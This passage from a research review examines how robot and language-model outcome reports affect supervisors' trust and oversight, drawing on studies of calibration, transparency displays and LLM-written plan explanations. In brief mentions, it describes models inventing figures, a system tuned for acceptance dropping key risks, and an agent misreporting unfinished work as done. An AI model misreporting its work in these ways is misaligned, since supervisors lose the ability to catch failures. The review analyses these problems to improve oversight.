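Here $a_{\text{robot}}$ and $a_{\text{person}}$ are the numbers of moves the robot and the person made. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the control proportion is 0.5. People took over more when the informed label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". They did not distinguish significantly between "bad" and "very bad", or between "good" and "very good", so they used the labels mainly to decide whether to take over or leave the robot alone.

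Reliance therefore moved in the right direction, though not necessarily by the right amount. Participants still let robots with poor labels do some of the driving. Conlon and colleagues suggest this may reflect a bias towards automation, but the payment rules could also explain it. Each task started with 5 bonus points, and a person lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each move made by hand. Steering by hand for a whole 30-move trip would therefore use up 3 points and leave 2. Even if steering by hand were perfectly safe, it would pay better than automatic driving only when the robot had more than a 60% chance of failing. Some people who seemed to trust a poor robot too much may therefore have made a reasonable choice.

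### People also followed random labels

Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. This may be their most important result, because it changes how to interpret the shift in control. A random label is unrelated to the craters ahead, so someone who takes over because of one is simply obeying it. People who take over because of an informed label may be doing the same, in which case their reliance is only as well calibrated as the label.

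Any fault in a report can then affect the supervisor's decisions. The delivery robot's label might come from ten simulated trips that happened to contain no collisions, or from a map that leaves out the boxes in the corridor. A supervisor who had learned to follow the labels would be slower to intervene than one who had never seen a label and was watching the robot.

The size of the danger is uncertain. The paper's main analysis of control combines random and informed labels without testing the random ones separately. The paper also leaves random labels out of its tests of failures and trust, so it doesn't estimate how many additional failures a misleading label causes. Participants did only about four tasks with labels, which gave them little time to discover the problem. In a 60-trial experiment by Lee and Moray, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, people's trust in a simulated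 juice plant depended on their earlier trust as well as on the plant's performance and faults. Over a longer period, people might learn to ignore a robot whose labels were worthless.

Even the informed labels may have been wrong for half the robots. According to the paper, each robot ran its simulations with its proper policy. If so, the labels would have been too optimistic for a robot that moved at random half the time, because it would have received the same labels as one that drove well.

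### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch a robot's mistakes. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. In each of three missions, the participant searched eight buildings in a simulated foreign town. A robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. The participant then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal in the simulation, and the participant had to restart the mission.

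Three of the six versions of the robot were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that missed armed gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. In each group of three, one version gave only its verdict, one added its confidence as a percentage, and one described what its camera, chemical sensor and microphone had picked up. In the table, trust is a rating of the robot's ability from 1 to 7, and compliance is the share of decisions that matched the robot's advice.

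| | Verdict only | Percentage confidence | Sensor observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot: trust | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Faulty robot: compliance | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Faulty robot: correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Reliable robot: trust | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Reliable robot: compliance | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Reliable robot: correct decisions | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

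With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved trust and decisions. The rise in compliance was not significant, and a rise is not obviously good news when the robot is faulty. But the published averages make it possible to work out what lay behind it. Let *r* be the share of the robot's verdicts that are right, *a* the share of right verdicts that people follow, and *b* the share of wrong verdicts that they follow. Then

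$$\text{compliance} = ra + (1-r)b, \qquad \text{correct} = ra + (1-r)(1-b)$$

Wang and colleagues give the robot's error rate as 16.7%, so *r* is 0.833. If that rate was the same in every group, solving the two equations gives these estimates.

| Faulty robot | Verdict only | Percentage confidence | Sensor observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 57% | 28% | 34% |

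People who received an explanation followed good advice more often and bad advice about half as often. These changes partly cancelled out, so the overall rate of following advice showed little of the improvement. Always obeying the faulty robot would have made people right in 83% of decisions, but those without an explanation did worse. They had probably learned from the robot's mistakes to ignore it sometimes, but had no way of telling when.

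The percentages helped because they could be lower when the robot was wrong. When the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up hostile conversation, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that a participant could have followed a rule such as ignoring any verdict with less than 75% confidence.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. With only a verdict, people trusted the reliable robot about two points more than the faulty one. With percentages, they trusted the two almost equally, although one was always right and the other missed gunmen. By that measure, calibration got worse. Wang and colleagues argue that the faulty robot's ratings may have risen because it became more useful. This seems fair, because a scout that shows when it is unsure is better than one that makes the same mistakes without warning. But there is no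 way to tell whether 6.15 is the right rating for it, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to being right 83% of the time.

Explanations did not help when the robot was always right. People who saw its confidence followed it slightly less than people who saw only its verdict, though the difference was not significant. Low reported confidence is a plausible reason. One sample message reports 78%, which is far too low for a robot that never errs, and a supervisor who takes that figure seriously will sometimes override a correct verdict.

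The comparison has two weaknesses. All the participants whom Wang and colleagues excluded for incomplete data had received explanations, so those who remained in these groups may have been more patient than the other participants. People who saw percentages also said they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage gives no information about that. They would not have known, for instance, that the camera needed repair.

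### The sentences about outcomes

Neither of these explanations was a full outcome report. Wang and colleagues also wrote templates for predictions and rewards, but did not test either in the six-robot experiment. A prediction might give a 33% probability that the participant will be injured without protective gear. For rewards, the robot calculates its expected reward for each goal separately, then picks a ready-made sentence based on whether the result is positive or negative. It might warn that a building is dangerous to enter without gear and add that the gear will slow the person down a little.

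A second paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), analysed data from 202 people. Almost all its averages for the original conditions are identical to those in the first paper, so it appears to contain the same data plus one more type of explanation, and does not count as a replication. In the added condition, the robot reported what two of its sensors had detected, and the sample message ends with the two reward sentences about danger and delay.

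With the faulty robot, this longer message was no better than a verdict alone. Trust averaged 4.28, and people decided correctly 74.0% of the time. By the same calculation as before, they followed about 59% of the wrong verdicts.

The likely cause is the missing microphone. If the camera missed a gunman, the message reported that it had detected none, exactly as it would in an empty building, so participants could not tell the two cases apart from the text. Because the sensor reports and reward sentences appeared together, the experiment cannot show the effect of the reward sentences alone. But a robot calculates its predictions from its beliefs, which a faulty camera also distorts, so a statement that the building was safe to enter would have repeated the mistake.

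### Supervising several vehicles

Military researchers have studied similar reports for people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. Many of their displays follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes. The model divides information into three levels. For the delivery robot, level 1 would cover its current plan, such as taking route B, and level 2 would give its reasons, such as keeping out of private offices. An outcome report belongs to level 3, which would add the robot's predictions and their uncertainty, such as 13 minutes and a 2% risk of collision.

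In Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants carried out missions with a mixed group of vehicles. A planning agent offered a first and second choice for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Each participant did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

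People were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when the display included all three levels. Their reported trust also rose with each level, but their workload and response times did not. The result is encouraging because the agent's mistakes resembled the case of the boxes in the corridor, which the supervisor knows about and the planner does not. A prediction can help a supervisor notice such a mismatch. However, the third level always appeared with the first two, so we cannot tell from the experiment how predictions would work without reasons.

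Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Participants again performed best with the most information, this time including uncertainty, but they took longer to respond. Selkowitz and colleagues ran an experiment with a robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers. When the display added predictions, participants trusted the robot more and were better at predicting its future state, though they could read some of the answers off the display. Their task was to keep track of the robot while looking out for threats, so their greater trust does not show that they would have known when to overrule it.

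An experiment by Wright and colleagues shows that a rise in trust can be misleading. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how old the information was. The second group chose routes best and was least complacent, but reported less trust than the other two.

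The 2018 review suggests that participants found the age of the information ambiguous, although it should have been useful because an hour-old fog report may be out of date.

### Good advice is easier to accept than bad advice is to reject

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) recorded separately how often students accepted good and bad advice. Each of the 131 students had to choose the better of two vehicles in 200 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain could change all three. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

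In half the missions, the display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each concern. In the other half, it also showed the predicted figures for both vehicles and how the Recommender had adjusted them for route conditions. When the Recommender was wrong, it had omitted a condition or miscalculated its effect, which a careful reader could see in the fuller display. The table gives the results for people who saw no confidence labels.

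| | Basic display | Display with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Reported trust, 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |

The fuller display raised the overall share of correct choices from about 82% to 86%. The basic display may not have helped, since the same people had been right 84% of the time in practice missions with no advice. Sensitivity improved only because people accepted more good advice. They accepted just over a quarter of the bad advice with either display.

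Predicted outcomes therefore reduced disuse, where a supervisor rejects a sound plan, but not misuse, where the supervisor accepts a bad one. Whether that is a good result depends on the consequences of each error. Rejecting a sound plan for the delivery robot might waste five minutes, while accepting a bad one might lead to a broken tray of glassware.

About half the participants also saw a label that said whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in advance that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the Recommender was right at exactly those rates. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, trust, workload or speed, but people did respond to them. They rejected 74% of bad advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted more good advice when it was highly confident, and the two changes offset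 each other. On the highly confident missions, people chose correctly about 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

Percentages helped Wang's participants, but accurate labels did not help Tatasciore's. This may be because Wang's participants could not see inside a building before they entered it, so they had little other information. Tatasciore's participants could work out the answer themselves and were quite good at it, so a label added less. If this explanation is right, a confidence label will help most when the supervisor is far from the robot and has few other sources of information.

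Reporting an aid's confidence may also lead people to reject good advice. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots continually updated information about how confident an aid was in its advice on icing. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* cites their study as evidence that such updates improve calibration and team performance. Tatasciore and colleagues add that many of the pilots adopted a rule of always disagreeing with the aid when its confidence was low, even though its advice was sometimes right.

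Other experiments with unmanned vehicles have had mixed results on misuse. Two earlier studies from Tatasciore's group also found that fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, fuller displays made people worse at rejecting bad advice and at telling it from good. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* varied both the reliability of the advice and how much the display explained, with 193 participants. Fuller displays helped people reject bad advice when they knew the system was less reliable, but not when they believed it was highly reliable.

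That last result suggests that people check a report only if they already have some doubt. A supervisor who has watched the delivery robot complete hundreds of trips may stop reading its predictions closely and so miss the one that gives route A a 40% risk of collision. A separate warning for unusual predictions might help. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that most researchers try to keep trust calibrated by showing information continuously, and that very few have tried to detect and correct poor calibration.

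Where trust comes from may also matter. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a brain-imaging study, describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on seeing how it worked led to more correct rejections.

Fuller reports rarely increased supervisors' workload in these experiments. Participants in Tatasciore's study found their work slightly easier with predictions, and workload did not rise in the experiments by Mercado, Stowers or Selkowitz. In a study by Helldin and colleagues, however, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but increased workload and slowed decisions. A literature review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, covers 17 studies.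 Nine of them measured how well people understood the situation, and transparency either improved their understanding or had no effect.

### Could a utility value calibrate reliance?

As with the experiments on understanding, none of these experiments tested utility values against descriptions of outcomes. They compared more information with less, or informed labels with none. Conlon's labels came from the robot's total reward, with 0 as the threshold, so they were closer to a utility forecast in words than to a description of events.

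It is unclear whether such reports make trust match the planner's ability better than utility values do, because people can use a number as a warning without understanding it. In Conlon's task, the robot gained 100 points at the goal, lost 100 in a crater and lost 1 for every move. A safe 30-move trip was worth 70 points. If the robot had an even chance of falling into a crater after 15 moves, the value would be about −22. A participant who had seen trips worth 70 go well and trips worth −22 go badly could learn to take over when the number was low, without knowing what it measured.

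Learning what the utility values mean would take practice, and what people learned would apply only while the rewards stayed the same. If a designer added 100 points to every total, the dangerous trip would be worth 78, more than the safe trip was worth before, and a participant relying on the old values would leave the robot in control. A report of a 50% chance of falling into a crater would not change. A useful experiment would therefore run long enough for people to learn the values, then shift them without altering the robot's behaviour. Only the people who saw utilities would have to learn again.

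## What changes when a language model writes the report?

Most of the programs described so far write their reports by filling in templates. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions the designer didn't anticipate and reword an answer for a particular reader, but it can also write something the planner never calculated.

If a separate planner chose route B, a program can check the language model's description of it against the planner's figures. If the language model chose the route itself, there may be no rewards, probabilities or Q-values to check the description against.

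### Explaining which goals conflict

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cases where no single plan can meet all of a user's goals. The user picks the goals a plan must meet, a conventional planner looks for a plan that meets them, and the user asks about the goals that plan leaves out.

The answers come from two lists that the planning software calculates, one of conflicts and one of corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although dropping any one would make the rest possible. A correction is a smallest set of goals that the user could give up to make all the others possible.

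Suppose the delivery robot can take only route A, B or E, and its supervisor wants delivery within ten minutes, a collision risk below 5% and no private offices crossed. Route E is fast and safe enough, and route B is safe enough and avoids the offices. No route is both fast enough and clear of offices, so the only conflict is between speed and privacy. The supervisor could read that the robot can arrive within ten minutes or stay out of the offices, but not both. This report needs no penalty points because the supervisor decides which goal matters more.

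Four copies of one language model, GPT-4.1-mini, handle the conversation. One suggests questions, one interprets the user's question, one turns new goals into formal logic, and one writes the answers. The copy that writes the answers receives the question, the conflicts, the corrections, and lists of the goals that the current plan does and does not meet. It does not receive the plan itself or how much each goal is worth to the user. It is instructed to answer "using only the conflicts and the resolutions" (the corrections), but it may select among them and summarise them.

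These instructions make a false answer less likely but do not detect one. Some claims would be simple to check. For example, giving up a set of goals solves the problem only if the set includes at least one goal from every conflict. If the model advised the delivery robot's supervisor to relax the collision limit, a program could reject the advice because that limit is not part of any conflict.

The researchers recruited 131 people online to plan a family's afternoon from 19 possible activities, with 224 conflicts and 313 corrections between them. Each activity was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. Neither the planner nor the language model had access to the point values. One group talked to the language model, while the other chose from a fixed list of questions and read template answers.

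| | Language model (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Found the best plan | 10 people | 9 people |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not significant, but people who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Better wording may be one reason, but the language-model version also suggested questions. These made up 62% of the questions people asked, and a single one could check every remaining goal at once. The model was also instructed to be nice, which may have improved its ratings.

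Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. People chose how many questions to ask, so the correlation does not show that asking more raised their scores.

Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 of the questions by hand and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether its answers were correct, because summarised explanations are difficult to judge and they considered this outside the paper's scope. Some answers that people found helpful may have been wrong.

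Letting users ask about goals is still an improvement on systems that make them describe an alternative course of action. *TalkToAgent*, which its developers tested on a system of linked tanks, requires users to specify the alternative actions or policy they want to compare. Its developers hope a later version will work backwards from the result a user wants. A supervisor could then ask for delivery within ten minutes without proposing a route.

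### Fitting the report to the reader

An engineer and a finance manager may want different reports on the same plan. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that adjusts a report's level of detail, tone and format. Its language model receives the original problem description, the planner's input file, the finished plans and the type of reader. It must then summarise the actions, explain the trade-offs between plans and present the best one.

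COMPASS chooses the style with a planner of its own, which estimates hidden facts about the reader, such as how attentive they are. This planner maximises the expected acceptance of the report. For each type of reader and each style, it estimates the chance of acceptance as

$$r=\frac{\text{accepted}+1}{\text{accepted}+\text{rejected}+2}$$

In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted 29 reports written as paragraphs and rejected 8, for an estimated acceptance rate of 77%. After more feedback, the totals were 34 accepted and 57 rejected, the estimate fell to 38%, and COMPASS switched to step-by-step lists.

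Acceptance is a poor target for reports to supervisors, because people can accept a report they misunderstand. If supervisors accept short reports more often, COMPASS will learn to write short reports, even if they leave out what the supervisors need.

The demonstration also included an expert at the end of a long day. COMPASS predicted low attention and prompted the language model for a concise, bulleted summary of only the necessary details. The language model selects those details. For the delivery robot, it might leave out the 10% collision risk on route A when a tired supervisor is least likely to ask about it. A designer could prevent this by listing facts that every version must include.

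Vázquez and colleagues tested two sets of plans, one for a construction site and one for a farm, with 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and 4 experts in finance or management. Each participant read a report, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and then read a new version. They rated all three features both times. The table shows how many of these ratings changed.

| Readers and plan | Higher | Same | Lower |
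|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, construction | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| AI experts, farm | 24 | 10 | 11 |
| Non-experts, construction | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Non-experts, farm | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| Finance and management experts, construction | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Finance and management experts, farm | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Ratings fell in 53 of 192 cases, even though the second version followed the participants' choices. The experiment also did not test the most ambitious part of COMPASS, inferring preferences from predictions of attention, because participants stated their preferences. Most participants said the new version helped them understand the plan better, but they did not have to answer questions about it.

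Five other people then tried to identify the intended reader of each report. They chose correctly about 50% of the time for the construction reports and 62% for the farm reports, compared with 33% for guessing among the three types. They could therefore see some differences in style, but they found reports for non-experts hard to recognise. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms from the planner, such as "Pareto optimality", made many reports look written for AI experts.

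Language models can also introduce errors before planning starts. In COMPASS, a language model turns the written description of a problem into the planner's input files. On 20 versions of the construction problem, DeepSeek-V3.2's files always led to a workable plan, while those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 4 times each. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete descriptions, such as one in which no robot or worker could do the finishing work. If all three models received the same descriptions, DeepSeek would have had to add something to make the incomplete ones workable. A report could then match the planner's figures exactly and still be wrong about the actual building site.

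### Keeping the figures correct

Two systems that explain the same kind of planner show how much depends on which component does the calculations. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures, focusing mostly on moves that look promising. The search produces a large tree of situations, with each one's visit count and average value.

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, do not let the language model interpret this record alone. They built their system for a transport service that assigns vehicles to passengers' requests. It answers a question about a particular decision in four steps:

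1. A language model matches the question to one of 26 types.
2. It translates the question into variables and a logical formula.
3. Ordinary software evaluates the formula on the search record and returns a number or a true-or-false result.
4. A language model writes an answer from that result.

The researchers prepared 620 questions with reference answers and ran each one three times. On an automatic test of factual consistency, GPT-4o alone scored 42% and Llama 3.1 alone scored 26%. With the logical calculations added, the scores rose to 72% for a GPT model and 68% for Llama. These are large improvements, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed. The test comes from research on text summaries and makes mistakes, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

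This design requires experts to write new question types and formulas for each new task. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) removes the formulas and gives a language model the statistics directly. When a user asks a what-if question about a move the search has not explored, the system runs more simulations from that point, so the answer is based on new calculations instead of the language model's guess.

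They tested the system on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to avoid holes and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. The language model correctly identified the situation in the question 20 times, but the action only 15 times. The final answer mentioned all the required information, such as the chosen action and its risk, in 15 cases. An answer could pass this check even if the risk it gave was wrong.

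Their sample explanation contains such a problem. According to the text, the agent moved left because left had the highest average value, −0.733, and rejected moving down partly because of a high risk of 34.1%. A few lines later, the risk is given as 78.4% for moving down and 58.4% for moving left. If 34.1% were correct, moving down would be the safer choice, and avoiding risk could not explain the agent's decision. Lu and colleagues point out that the explanation also ignores some of the available moves without giving a reason.

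A program could catch the contradiction by comparing every figure in the text with the search record. The designer could also have the language model leave gaps for the figures, which ordinary software would then fill in. Neither method would check the report's explanations, since a sentence can contain the right figures and still give the wrong reason.

A language model given correct information may still stray from it. In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) measured how closely six language models followed three textbooks when answering 90 programming questions. Without access to the books, the models' median adherence was 0%. When a standard search tool gave them relevant passages, the median was only 22% to 40%, depending on the model.

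The planner is the language model's only source for the delivery robot's collision risk, so if the figure in the report did not come from the planner, the model made it up. By contrast, the model's answer to a programming question can be correct without coming from a particular textbook, because the model has learned about programming from many other sources.

Sovrano and Bacchelli also developed a method that made answers follow the textbooks more closely, and tested the answers on 165 people. The method did not reduce people's satisfaction or their impression that the answers were correct. A designer can therefore ask for closer adherence without necessarily making a report less pleasant to read.

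### Templates can be wrong too

A template can also contain a claim that the planner has not established. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules nurses and explains its choices without a language model. The program loses 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference and more for leaving a shift short of staff. When a manager asks why a nurse has a certain shift, the program forbids that assignment, makes a new schedule and looks for new penalties. It then prints the rule behind each one, so the manager reads about a nurse's preferred shift rather than a 3-point penalty.

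In one example, a manager asks why Howard is not on the day shift on 8 February. The program replies that all possible schedules with Howard on that shift would break a rule, and that another nurse, Yanni, would lose her preferred shift. But the search had not finished. The program stops searching after five seconds if the scheduler has stalled, and uses the latest schedule found. A better schedule might exist, so the search did not support the claim about "all possible schedules".

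Merhout and Inclezan showed this explanation and a simpler one to 12 people. Nine said each explanation made sense at first reading. For Howard's schedule, five wanted more information, but they had no way of knowing that the program had overstated its result. Correcting this template once fixes every later report that uses it, but a language model may make a different mistake each time, so somebody has to check each report.

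### Testing whether the stated reason mattered

People often find an explanation helpful when it fits what they can see. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues had a language model explain agents' behaviour using only records of their situations and actions. Its explanations were as helpful to people as a human expert's. But several reasons can fit the same behaviour. A delivery robot that always takes route B might be avoiding offices, collisions or both, and a language model could convincingly give any of these as the reason.

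One way to test an explanation is to change the situation and see whether the robot changes its choice. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a language-model system that does this. The system drafts an explanation and lists its main claims. For each claim, it plans up to three changes to the situation that could prove the claim false, and predicts how the agent would behave if the claim were true. It then makes the changes, compares the agent's behavior with the predictions, and rewrites the explanation.

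With the original rewards, the delivery robot values route B at 86.6 points and route A at 80, so it takes route B. If the language model writes that the robot avoided route A because of the private offices there, the system can test this by removing the offices from route A. Route A is then worth 90 points and the robot switches to it, so the explanation passes the test. If the model writes that the collision risk was the reason, the system can remove all the risk from route A. That raises route A only to 82 points, and the explanation fails because the robot still takes route B.

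Changing one thing at a time can miss reasons that work together. If the designer raises the collision penalty from 20 points to 200, route A becomes worth 62 and route B becomes worth 83.

| Change to route A | Value of route A | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | Route B |
| Remove the offices | 72 | Route B |
| Remove the collision risk | 82 | Route B |
| Remove both | 92 | Route A |

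Neither change alone makes the robot switch, so a simple test would reject both reasons, even though together they explain the choice. A claim that passes a few tests can also still be false, and the instructions in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* warn the language model not to treat passing as proof.

### When the language model makes the plan

Fouilhé and colleagues leave the planning to conventional software because they doubt that language models can plan complex tasks reliably on their own. That reason may not last, since one of the papers they cite on this point, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

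A language model that plans a delivery might predict that the trip will take 13 minutes and probably go well. This prediction is already an outcome report, so nobody has to translate a utility value into words. But it may be wrong, and the model may have written it without using it to choose the route.

A supervisor can record such predictions before each job and compare them with the results, but as with trust, being right on average isn't enough. If an agent completes 90 of 100 jobs, predicting a 90% chance of success for every job doesn't help the supervisor identify the ten that will fail. Another agent with the same record might predict 98% for 80 of the jobs and 58% for the other 20. If both figures are accurate, a supervisor who checks only those 20 jobs will find about eight of the ten failures. The results must come from an independent record, because an agent that mistakes an unfinished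 job for a finished one would also mark its own prediction as correct.

Changing the situation also works as a test when the planner is a language model. If the model's stated reason for choosing route B is to avoid disturbing people, the supervisor can tell it that the offices are empty and ask for a new plan. One trial is not enough, because a language model can give different answers to identical requests. If it chooses route B in eight runs out of ten when the offices are occupied and in seven out of ten when they are empty, the difference could easily be chance.

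People who review such plans may approve a bad one because it looks sensible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary. But plans that only seemed plausible easily misled users into trusting the agents.

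The length of an explanation can also mislead. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Readers of the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's confidence, readers' confidence moved closer to the model's, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

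Those experiments used factual questions, not plans, but a long report on a plan could have a similar effect.
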